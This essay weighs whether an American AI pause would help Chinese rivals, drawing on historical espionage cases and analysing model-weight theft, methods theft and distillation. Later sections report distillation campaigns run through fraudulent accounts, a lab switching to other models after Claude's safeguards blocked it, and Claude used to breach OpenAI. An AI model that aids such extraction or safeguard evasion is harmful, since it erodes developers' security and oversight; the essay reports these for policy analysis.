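Suppose a follower is six months behind and normally keeps pace with the leader, with half of its progress coming from its own research and half from copying. As the gap closes, its progress from copying shrinks in proportion. If the leader stops for six weeks, the follower loses about two days of progress, and the gap shrinks from 6 months to 4.7. If the leader stops for six months, the follower makes 4.7 months of progress instead of six and is still 1.3 months behind. It catches up after a little more than eight months, compared with six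 if its progress did not depend on the leader.

In this example, a leader's pause slows the follower, but a short pause barely does, and the leader always loses more time than the follower. A follower that depended more on copying would slow down more, as the laggard does in Gan's simulation of an inspected pause.

The effect on followers also depends on the kind of pause. Followers can distil only models that they can use, so Anthropic's pretraining delay takes nothing away from them until the delayed model would have come out. The 14-day wait applies to research inside the company. A pause in releases, which Anthropic has also adopted, affects followers more directly. But they can copy OpenAI's or Google's newest model instead, and a follower that can steal a model's weights does not need the model to be released.

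There is little evidence on how strong this effect is. Dearnaley suspected that Chinese companies had started to fall behind because Anthropic and OpenAI had made distillation harder. If he is right, copying matters a good deal, but he gave no figures, and making copying harder is not the same as pausing.

DeepSeek's new policy creates another way for an American slowdown to affect a Chinese company. The policy places a model in the strictest tier if, in any of four areas of risk such as cyberattacks, it matches the leading closed models available online. If American companies stopped releasing better models, DeepSeek's would reach that tier sooner than if the Americans raced ahead, and DeepSeek would have to show a wider margin of safety before releasing the weights. The effect would be limited. DeepSeek relies on expert judgment rather than fixed thresholds. The four areas also do not include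 military use, so the policy would not keep an unreleased model from the Chinese army.

### How much of the lead to spend

Amodei opposes a halt, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He would slow down only as far as America's lead allows, and would protect that lead by keeping advanced chips from China and cracking down on distillation and theft. He hopes other companies will follow Anthropic's example. He writes that companies become much more interested in a safety practice when people who turned down their job offers say they chose Anthropic because of it.

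The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that this is a worthwhile trade-off. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argues that Anthropic has to stay near the front to set an example, and that staying there encourages its rivals to go faster as well as be more careful. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field.

Amodei wants to gain a year or two, but by his own account American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Unless export controls widen the lead or China also slows down, the United States cannot slow down by a year or two and stay ahead.

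Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from the same shortage of time. He thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown, far more than any American lead could cover, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume research as slowly as he could without losing the race.

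Critics reply that a pause would give rivals the lead. Thompson writes in *How China Thinks About AI* (2026) that he often hears people argue that America can't slow down unless China does, and that China won't. He says many of them admit that they are not experts on China. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du use game theory to reach a similar conclusion in the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026). They describe both laboratories and governments as facing a prisoner's dilemma, and recommend that the two sides cooperate on incidents, which would not require either to slow down.

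No American company has stopped for long enough to test either the critics' forecast about China or Lifland's hope. Anthropic's six-week delay is a weak test because it was short, outsiders could not check it, and Amodei combined it with calls for tighter controls on China. Zhang writes that political analysts in Beijing tend to look for a coordinated plot behind what American companies do, and they could easily read this combination as a plan to protect the lead.

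A longer pause would be a clearer signal, but it would also use up more of the lead. In the example above, stopping for six months reduced a six-month lead to less than six weeks. If China had not agreed to anything by then, the United States would have very little lead left for Lifland's fallback of resuming slowly.

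## How much did spying speed up earlier weapons programmes?

A follower that relies on published papers and released products learns only what the leader lets it see. Spies can supply the rest, but the follower still has to turn what they steal into a working weapon. In the best-documented case, the Soviet atomic bomb, that took about four years.

### What the atomic spies passed on

The Soviet Union had good nuclear physicists before it had spies in the American project. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001) reports that by 1937 they were using Europe's first cyclotron, a particle accelerator. In 1941 two of them, Yulii Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich, worked out that a bomb would need kilograms of uranium rather than tons. British scientists had recently reached the same conclusion. The German invasion that June stopped most of the Soviet work.

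A spy in London sent a secret British report on the atomic bomb to Moscow in October 1941, but nobody there acted on it for about a year. The historian David Holloway gives two reasons in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). German troops were advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that information this good was a trap. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who came to lead the Soviet project, first saw the report in late 1942. He could tell that very good physicists had written it, and concluded that a bomb was much more feasible than he had thought.

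The most valuable material came later from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bombs. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee who arrived with the British team, described the plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki. He also reported measurements of plutonium that Soviet scientists could not make themselves because they had no plutonium. Theodore Hall, who was 19 when he volunteered to spy, independently described the same bomb. Other spies reported on the uranium enrichment plants. Altogether, the spies passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material.

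How much a spy could steal depended on his job. Fuchs attended meetings across the laboratory and had helped to design an enrichment plant. Oscar Seborer, a technician whom historians identified as a spy only in 2019, worked mainly on the circuit that fired the detonators. In *Oscar Seborer*, a paper from the Los Alamos laboratory, Carr (2020) judges that Seborer's information merely supplemented what Fuchs supplied.

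Soviet intelligence was looking for practical knowledge. In 1943 Boris Podolsky, a theoretical physicist who had written a famous paper with Einstein, approached it with an offer, but nothing came of it. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *John Earl Haynes's Interview* (2017), Russia already had plenty of theorists, and the KGB wanted people who knew how to turn theory into a working bomb.

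Having two sources for the design mattered because one could have been a plant. If each source had a one-in-five chance of being false, and the two were independent, the chance that both were false would be one in 25. The real gain was smaller, since American counterintelligence could have run both, but it still mattered a lot to scientists who believed they might be shot if the test failed. Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov copied the American design because they were under pressure to finish quickly. Even after the explosion on 29 August 1949, Beria asked a physicist who had watched American tests in 1946 whether this one looked the same.

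### What the Americans published

Some of the help was public. The bombing of Hiroshima showed everyone that an atomic bomb worked. Within a week the US government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the project by the physicist Henry Smyth. It described the project's scale and the main ways of producing the material for a bomb, but left out how to design the bomb itself.

In 1946 the Soviet Union printed 30,000 copies of the Smyth Report, the US government's public account of the atomic bomb project, in Russian and sold them for five roubles each, according to Chernyshev (2025), a physicist at the weapons laboratory that Khariton once ran. Soviet engineers used the book as a guide to methods and a checklist of problems to solve.

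Moscow could give the Smyth Report to anyone, but Kurchatov could show the spies' material to very few people. Many of his scientists thought that another Soviet team was working on the same problems, and his reputation for brilliant intuition came partly from his secret reading. The report therefore probably did more to train the thousands of people who built the plants, while the spies contributed more to the bomb.

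### How much time the spies saved

Estimates range from nothing to about three years. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) gives Holloway's view as "months or even years". In *Stalin and the Bomb*, Holloway estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying, which implies that spying saved two to three years. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) mentions estimates of about two years. These are informed judgments, and none comes from a calculation that others could check.

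In *Why spy?*, Wellerstein (2015) thinks it is hard to quantify how much time spying saved the Soviet atomic bomb project, because Soviet scientists did not fully trust the stolen data and redid all the work themselves. Michael Gordin suggests in *Red Cloud at Dawn* that the spies may have saved no time, though they "surely saved much uncertainty". But checking a design is usually quicker than inventing one, so spying seems to have saved at least some time.

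Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects American forecasts from the 1940s of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb. The forecasters did not allow for spying, so comparing their dates with the actual one gives a rough idea of how much time it saved. In 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard expected a Soviet bomb in about six years, and in 1946 Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz expected one in five. Both forecasts point to 1951, two years after the actual test. Most of these scientists did not know that the United States and its allies had secretly secured 97 per cent of the world's known uranium. If they had known, they would probably have predicted a later date, and spying would appear to have saved more time.

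The shortage of uranium is also the main reason to doubt that knowledge determined how quickly the Soviet Union built the bomb. Soviet mines produced 7 tons of uranium ore concentrate in 1945, according to Chernyshev. The first experimental reactor, which started up in December 1946, needed nearly 48 tons of uranium metal and oxide, and the first reactor for making plutonium needed 150 tons. Chernyshev argues that an earlier decision to build the bomb would hardly have produced one sooner, because the necessary materials weren't available.

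In 1945 the Soviet physicist Khariton found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. Kurchatov, who led the Soviet bomb project, told him that it saved a year on the first reactor, according to Holloway, or several years, according to Chernyshev. This one stockpile may therefore have saved as much time as the spies did. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project in some way, about a third of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe.

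A nuclear bomb needs both a design and fissile material, and if a country works on them at the same time, the slower job determines when the bomb is ready. Suppose making the plutonium takes four years with or without spying. If spying cuts the design work from five years to three, the bomb is ready one year sooner rather than two. If the design would take only four years without spying, spying saves no time.

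Kurchatov's Soviet programme had the American design in 1945 and aimed to test a bomb in 1947, but trouble with the reactors and plants delayed it by two years. Workers finished shaping the plutonium in August 1949, the month of the test. A better description of the bomb would not have produced the plutonium any sooner.

However, the spies also shortened the slower job. Chernyshev writes that Kurchatov decided to concentrate on plutonium in 1943, after learning that the Americans had a working reactor. The alternative was highly enriched uranium, which Soviet plants could not make in quantity until 1950 or 1951. The first Soviet bomb to use it exploded in 1951. If the Soviet Union had chosen enriched uranium and produced it no faster, its first test would have come about two years later. It might have produced the uranium faster by putting all its resources into enrichment, or more slowly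 without the stolen reports on the subject. Still, this gives some support to the estimate of about two years.

Stolen ideas could also mislead. Two Soviet groups began work on the hydrogen bomb in 1948. Zeldovich's group received early American ideas from Fuchs. Sakharov's group did not, and his own idea led to the weapon that the Soviet Union tested in 1953. The stolen concept had not worked for the Americans. Soviet work on it continued until early 1954 without producing a usable design, as Holloway explains in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*.

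Even gaining two years may have had large consequences. Before he had a bomb, Stalin turned down North Korean requests to invade the South, but he agreed in 1950. Some historians think he expected the bomb to deter the United States from intervening, although the communist victory in China also influenced his decision.

### The copied bomber

The Soviet Union needed an aircraft that could deliver its bombs. In 1944 three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings near Vladivostok after raids on Japanese targets, and the Soviet Union, still neutral in the war with Japan, kept them. In 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the aircraft. His engineers took one apart, flew another and saved the third for reference. Their copy, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947.

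Soviet engineers copying a complete American aircraft knew it wasn't disinformation, but they still had to work out what each of about 100,000 parts was made of and how to manufacture it. American mills rolled sheet metal to fractions of an inch and Soviet mills to millimetres, so for many parts the engineers had to choose between a sheet that was slightly too heavy and one that was slightly too weak. They were able to use a Soviet engine because Soviet factories had been building American aircraft engines under licence since the 1930s.

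The Tu-4, the Soviet copy of the B-29, first flew about two years after Stalin ordered it. Boeing had taken about as long to get from the prototype order to the B-29's first flight. Copying was therefore no faster than the original development, but it was probably much faster than designing a Soviet bomber of the same quality would have been. The Tu-4 entered service in about 1949, five years after the B-29 first saw combat. By 1951 Soviet-built jet fighters were shooting down B-29s over Korea, so the Tu-4 was already becoming obsolete.

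### East Germany's stolen technology

For both the bomb and the bomber, historians have to guess how long the work would have taken without copying. Economists can make somewhat better estimates for East German industry, because they can compare many sectors. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, kept a database of what its informants abroad sent home. It lists 189,725 pieces of information from 1970 to 1989, with the arrival date and the source's code name for each, according to BSE Focus' *The benefits of industrial espionage*.

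Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, asked whether East German sectors that received more stolen information caught up faster with the same sectors in West Germany. They measured the gap in total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital.

Glitz and Meyersson found that East German sectors that received more information from spying caught up with West Germany faster. ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany Would Have Been* (2022) puts the effect at 7.3 percentage points of the gap for each standard deviation of extra information, a measure of how widely the flow of information varied. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without spying, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. For example, if East German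 productivity was half the West German level, it would have been 43 per cent. An earlier version of their study, circulated in 2017, put the difference at a similar 6.3 percentage points.

This gain is real but modest for twenty years of work by a very large intelligence service. Most of it came from relatively few high-quality pieces of information. The effect was larger in sectors already close to the West German level, presumably because they had the machines and skilled staff to use what they received.

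The estimate is less certain because the Stasi did not choose its targets at random. If the government gave favoured industries more investment as well as more secrets, some of the gains attributed to spying may have come from the investment. Glitz and Meyersson allowed for other ways technology reached East Germany and still found the effect, but they could not rule out every such influence.

One study found that stolen technology displaced East Germany's own research. This may have been sensible at the time, since stealing a result can cost much less than discovering it, but it also left the country more dependent on West German progress.

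### Battleships and stealth fighters

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2018) argues that copying weapons has become much harder because weapons have become exponentially more complex, which has offset the help that copiers get from globalisation and better communications. Many scholars had assumed that a rising country benefits from being behind, because it can use the leader's research without paying for it.

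Complexity matters because the parts of a modern weapon interfere with one another. A change to a stealth fighter's engine can affect its heat, its weight and how visible it is to radar. Gilli and Gilli write in War on the Rocks that extremely minor mistakes can make a whole system fail or expose an aircraft to enemy countermeasures. Engineers learn to avoid such mistakes over decades of designing, testing and fixing aircraft. Much of what they learn is tacit knowledge, or know-how that comes from practice and isn't captured in documents, so a hacker who copies every file on a fighter does not get it. *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* (Gilli and Gilli 2019) concludes that China would still need long and expensive trial and error.

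Their two main cases are the German response to the British dreadnought and China's attempts to match American stealth fighters. HMS Dreadnought entered service in December 1906, and Germany had a comparable battleship in service less than three years later. The American F-22 entered service in 2005, but China's J-20 did not follow until 2017, although Chinese hackers had stolen data on American fighters. The first J-20s used Russian engines because China could not yet make good enough ones.

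The comparison is suggestive, but the two cases differed in more than complexity. Germany in 1906 was already one of the world's leading makers of steel, guns and ships, whereas China's aircraft industry in the 1990s was decades behind America's. Some of China's longer delay must be due to this weaker starting point. The case also doesn't show how long the J-20 would have taken without theft. If it would have taken twenty years rather than twelve, the hacking was very useful, even though it did not bring China level with America.

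Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues' *Correspondence* (2019), printed in the same journal as Gilli and Gilli's article, contains critical letters and a response. The Diplomat's *Why China's Technology Theft Poses a Bigger Challenge Than That of the* (2020) accepts that Soviet theft often failed for the reasons Gilli and Gilli give, but argues that China is better placed. China's factories supply technology companies around the world, and its students and universities take part in research everywhere. This gives China access to people and production methods as well as documents, and so to some of the tacit knowledge that hackers miss.

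Events since 2018 also count against the more confident version of the argument. China has built hundreds of J-20s and fitted newer ones with Chinese engines, and two new Chinese stealth aircraft were seen flying in December 2024. Gilli and Gilli could fairly reply that this took China decades of its own engineering. But theft can still help a rival catch up if it saves some of the work, even when the rival has to do the rest itself.

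Some weapons are simpler than stealth fighters. In 2025 the United States fielded LUCAS, a cheap attack drone modelled on Iran's Shahed-136. The Shahed has a small propeller engine and many parts that anyone can buy, so a country with a good aircraft industry can copy it quickly. Some military technology is therefore getting easier to copy, while the most advanced aircraft are getting harder to copy.

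### When theft closes a gap

| Technology | What the copier had | Main obstacle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet plutonium bomb | A written design from two sources | Uranium and reactors | Test four years later |
| Soviet hydrogen bomb | Early American ideas | The ideas did not work | No usable weapon from them |
| Tu-4 bomber | Three complete aircraft | Materials and parts | First flight two years after the order |
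| East German industry | Thousands of documents a year | Weak industries could not use them | A slightly narrower gap |
| Chinese stealth fighter | Computer files | Engines and making the parts work together | In service 12 years after the American one |

Theft helped most when the missing knowledge was simple enough to explain. In the atomic case, the most useful facts were that the bomb worked and that plutonium was a practical route to it, and a spy could have conveyed either in a sentence. The design took more pages, but a spy could still pass it on in writing. Documents could not have given Kurchatov the experience of running a plutonium plant.

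A country can fill some of that gap by bringing in foreign experts, because one willing expert can convey more tacit knowledge than a large archive. The Soviet Union brought about 250 German specialists into its atomic project. One of them, Nikolaus Riehl, showed the Soviets how to make pure uranium metal on an industrial scale, and was made a Hero of Socialist Labour, the country's highest civilian honour, for his part in the bomb.

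The copying country also needs an industry that can use what it steals, as the East German results show most clearly, but it can sometimes build that industry by force. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, wrote in 1948 that the Soviets could not have built a bomb within ten years even with complete blueprints, according to War on the Rocks. Industry was the bottleneck, as he expected, but the Soviets overcame it sooner than he predicted. Gordin's explanation is that Groves judged what the Soviet economy could do under normal circumstances and did not allow for Stalin's willingness to sacrifice everything else to the bomb.

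Finally, the copier has to believe what it has stolen. The Soviet Union lost about a year to distrust after the British report reached Moscow, though the war would have delayed the project anyway. Distrust later made Soviet scientists repeat work that the Americans had already done. The Soviets had no such doubts about the B-29, because they could see that it flew. A stolen document is less useful if the thief cannot test it, and the easier it is to test, the less a second spy's confirmation adds.

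## How far can espionage close a gap in AI?

A model's weights are a computer file, so a stolen copy performs exactly like the original, and the thief skips months of training and the research behind it. The thief could also check the copy the same day by running it, whereas Soviet physicists had to build a bomb before they could be sure that the stolen design worked. But the thief still needs computers to run the model and people who can build the next one.

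Rivals can also take training methods, chip designs and data. Through distillation they can copy some of a model's abilities without breaking into anything.

### Model weights

Stealing a model's weights mainly saves the computing power needed to train it, not the computing power needed to run it. Serving a large model to many users takes thousands of advanced chips, and American export controls restrict China's access to the best ones. If the leader can run a million copies of its best model at once, a laggard with a fifth of the computing power could run about 200,000 after stealing it. That is plenty for a planning staff or a team of hackers, but it leaves the laggard well behind in any work where more copies mean faster results.

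Stolen model weights do not show how the developers chose their data or rescued a failing training run. A thief can train the model further and remove its safeguards, but needs skilled staff to build a successor. An army would also have to connect the model to its own sensors and command software, test it and teach officers to use it, as it would with a model built in its own country.

In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, set out five security levels for protecting AI model weights. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and level 5 should stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. An early assessment, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, put most laboratories at level 2 or 3 and warned that reaching level 5 could take five years of research and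 development.

The leading laboratories have improved their security little since then. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported security assessments that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3, according to Mehta (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, as Faisal (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. But Anthropic had conceded much the same point in its August risk report, which described sophisticated insiders and the most advanced state hackers as "out of scope" for its safeguards and added that no other frontier developer could stop them either.

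In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and learned private details of its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had used its models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which had not been released to the public. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Mythos Preview was exposed for about two weeks, but that nobody took weights or breached the company's core networks. A company can cut off someone who can only query its model, which it cannot do once a thief has the weights.

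In September researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used Claude to reach OpenAI's private code, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). They were testing OpenAI's security, but a hostile intelligence service might have found the same weakness.

As of December 2026, there is no public case of a government stealing a frontier model's weights. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that all the American frontier laboratories are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party). Even if that is right, an informant inside a laboratory may have no access to the weights, just as some spies at Los Alamos saw only a small part of the bomb. But the lack of a known case is weak evidence that no theft has happened, because copying a file leaves the original in place and spying may come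 to light only after it has helped a rival. Klaus Fuchs, for example, did not confess until five months after the Soviet Union tested the bomb he had described.

### Methods, chip designs and data

A laboratory that steals a rival's methods can avoid repeating the rival's failed experiments. If the rival tried ten ways to improve training and one worked, the laboratory that learns which one can skip the other nine. It must still pay for the final training run, and a written description may omit the small adjustments that made the method work. Engineers who change employers take much of the same knowledge with them, often legally.

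In the best-documented case, the thief mostly took information about hardware and the software that runs it. Linwei Ding joined Google as an engineer in 2019. Prosecutors said he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. According to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), the files covered, among other things, Google's own AI chips, its custom networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding founded a Chinese company, Zhisuan, whose documents included a proposal to replicate and upgrade Google's platform.

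In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets (US Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). In August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit China's government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). In the ruling, he described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

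Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). In October, the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

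The case shows that one employee could steal a great deal over a year without much skill. It is weak evidence that such thefts close the gap, because there is no public sign that Zhisuan trained a competitive model. A stolen chip design saves years of engineering, but the thief still has to get the chip manufactured. Google designs its chips for Taiwan's most advanced factories. Chinese factories cannot buy the best chipmaking equipment, so engineers would have to adapt the design to them, much as Tupolev's engineers adapted the B-29 to Soviet sheet metal. The software may have been more useful, because a skilled team could apply its ideas to Chinese chips.

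Spies also target military AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes hackers whose targets and techniques fit Russian state espionage. They stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system and spent several days taking it apart, learning how the system was built, which parts it used, who supplied them and what the maker planned to sell next. Russia would need factories and components to copy such a drone, but it could use the same information to work out how to fool the drone, which takes much less industry.

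Some stolen secrets can be used without a factory or an AI model. Faisal reports that on 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency warned that unpublished discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption systems. A method of attacking encryption might fit in a few pages, even if AI models used enormous amounts of computing power to find it.

Stealing training data saves the cost of collecting and cleaning it. Anyone can gather ordinary web text, so it is hardly worth stealing, but expert solutions to hard problems are expensive to commission. Some of this material is for sale. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Even a large collection of civilian data would not train a targeting system to recognize an enemy's vehicles from the air.

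### Distillation

On 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of copying Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek to the House of Representatives' committee on China, according to Just Security, an American law and policy journal. Anthropic reported much larger numbers in September. The February breakdown in the table is Anthropic's, as reported in AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*.

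| Developer | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | None | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
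| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No new count | – |

Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's counts of traffic to Claude, and Anthropic competes with these companies and wants the US government to act against them. The counts also overstate how much training data the companies collected. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude and showed those customers Claude's answers, so part of the traffic just served customers. Zhipu used Claude largely to clean up material it had already collected.

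DeepSeek has responded to an earlier version of the charge. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, its researchers denied deliberately training the model behind R1, their first well-known reasoning model, on OpenAI's outputs, but acknowledged that the web pages they had collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The paper predates Anthropic's accusations.

It is also unclear how much of this is theft and how much is standard industry practice, a question Fortune (2026) raised. Anthropic calls distillation legitimate when a developer has permission, and developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic objects to the false accounts, the evasion of its ban on use in China, and the scale of the distillation.

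If the average exchange ran to 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain about 300 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion, about 50 times as many. A company that distils Claude therefore still needs a good model of its own to start from, and the computing power to build it.

The later stages of training, when a model learns to reason and use tools, need much less data. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that 800,000 carefully chosen examples could give much smaller models strong reasoning skills. Alibaba's total is nearly 190 times that. Anthropic says its experiments produced large gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected.

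Chinese developers also used Claude as an assistant. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used it to help build training environments and study model designs, and SenseTime used it to start and monitor training runs. Using Claude this way saves skilled labour, unlike copying its answers.

Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos, which is not available to the general public. Safeguards on a released model can also help, but whoever is trying to copy it may switch to another model. Zhipu tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills, gave up because of its safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model.

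In mid-2026, Congress was considering the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would create a legal framework against distillation by Chinese companies, and the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress review advanced chip sales to adversaries. The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, reported that both bills had bipartisan support.

### A stolen eight-month lead

Suppose a laggard is eight months behind the leader but normally progresses at the same rate. If it steals the weights of the leader's newest model, the capability gap falls to zero. The leader then makes a month of progress every month, while the laggard, with fewer chips and less know-how, can improve the stolen model by only half a month of progress every month. After 16 months, the gap is back to eight months. By then the laggard's own line of models has caught up with the improved stolen model, so the theft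 no longer helps.

If the laggard improves the stolen model at a fraction r of the leader's pace, the gap takes 8 / (1 − r) months to return to its old size. The benefit lasts eight months if the laggard cannot improve the model at all, and 40 months if it improves it at 80 per cent of the leader's pace. The gap might eventually grow wider than eight months if the laggard moved engineers and chips from its own models to the stolen one, much as stolen technology displaced some of East Germany's own research.

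If the leader finishes a new model every four months and the laggard steals each one immediately, the gap grows to two months before each theft and then drops to zero.

Stealing methods works more slowly. Suppose five months of the original eight-month gap came from not knowing the leader's methods and three from training more slowly on fewer chips. The laggard needs three months to train a model with the stolen methods, and by then the leader is three months ahead. If the laggard learns nothing more from the leader and develops methods at half the leader's pace, the gap will have grown back to eight months within 13 months of the theft. If it has a permanent source inside the leader's laboratory, the gap stays at three months.

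| What the laggard steals | Gap on the first day | After 4 months | After 8 months | After 12 months | After 16 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Weights, once | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Weights of every new model | 0 | 0–2 | 0–2 | 0–2 | 0–2 |
| Methods, once | 8 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 7.5 | 8 |
| Methods, continuously | 8 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A single theft of weights narrows the gap faster, but a lasting source of methods keeps it smaller in the long run. Over the first 16 months, the average gap is about four months in both cases. After that, the laggard that stole one model is eight months behind again, while the one with the source stays three months behind. Stealing both weights and methods is more effective than stealing either alone. If the methods raised the laggard's pace from half the leader's to 80 per cent of it, the gap eight months after the theft would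 be 1.6 months instead of four.

The table measures only the quality of the best model. In every row, the laggard still runs fewer copies and has to integrate the model into its own army. The rates are also guesses, and a laggard that used a stolen model for much of its research might improve that model at more than half the leader's pace.

### The size of the gap and the share due to copying

Most estimates from 2026 put China's best public models three to eight months behind America's. The Cipher Brief reports that DeepSeek acknowledged a gap of three to six months when it released its V4 model. The research group Epoch AI put the overall gap between the two countries at about seven months. In May, *After Mythos*, from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), put it at seven to eight months. In June, *'It's a hurricane warning'* (Nickel and Miller, 2026) cited estimates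 that China would have a model to rival Mythos within six to 12 months at most.

These figures leave out unreleased models. Carlos Perez, a security specialist at TrustedSec, told The Cipher Brief that China runs models outsiders cannot see, so the true gap could be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest. American companies also hold back models, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

Much of China's progress in AI requires no spying. Its developers read published research, hire well-trained engineers and run their own experiments. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have released the weights of many of their models, so each can study the others' work. DeepSeek released R1 more than a year before Anthropic made any accusations.

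The numbers are also evidence against distillation as the main explanation for DeepSeek's early success. In February, Anthropic attributed about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, less than a fifth of the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek drew largely from its own models in the R1 work. DeepSeek may have copied more from OpenAI. Just Security concludes that China's apparent efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone", but engineering could still account for most of them.

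Anthropic's own estimate implies a larger role for copying, though it can't be used to work out how much distillation contributes today. In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argued that the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped both distillation and the evasion of export controls. That is four to 17 months more than the present gap of seven or eight months. But part of the increase would come from denying Chinese companies the chips they obtain despite the controls, and part may come from AI speeding up AI research by then, which could widen a leader's advantage on its own.

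If the distillation campaigns were closing the gap quickly, it should have shrunk during 2026 as the campaigns grew. Public estimates show no clear trend, but they use different methods and mostly date from before the largest campaigns. The harvested exchanges also take time to affect new models.

### Can a lead that leaks pay for caution?

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued for putting security first in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that American laboratories could barely keep out amateur hackers and would soon face a full-scale effort by Chinese intelligence. His plan for the United States to use part of its lead for safety work later depends on espionage not erasing that lead first.

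Suppose a leader with an eight-month lead pauses for four months to work on safety. Without theft, it would resume with a four-month lead. But if the laggard steals the weights halfway through the pause and improves the model at half the leader's normal pace, the leader would resume a month behind.

Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that to improve it they would have to isolate systems from outside networks and limit what employees can see. Mehta reports that such steps could slow model development. If strict security cut the leader's pace by 10 per cent for two years, the leader would lose 2.4 months of its eight-month lead, whereas a theft would wipe out all of it. Counting only the lead on the day of the theft, the precautions are worthwhile if they prevent a theft that was otherwise more than 30 per cent likely.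 A leader that takes them is already holding back, and Anthropic gave the protection of its weights as one reason for delaying its next training run.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety work affects the race so little that even the direction of the effect is uncertain. If so, a small lead is enough to absorb any delay it causes. This is plausible for testing and safety research done alongside development, but a pause of several months would clearly cause a longer delay.

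If security is already bad and will stay bad for years, however, racing ahead arms the rival. The laggard that steals every new model gains a year of progress if the leader races for a year. If the leader stops for a year, the laggard has only the last stolen model to work from and makes six months of progress. Stopping halves the laggard's progress but leaves it six months ahead of the leader.

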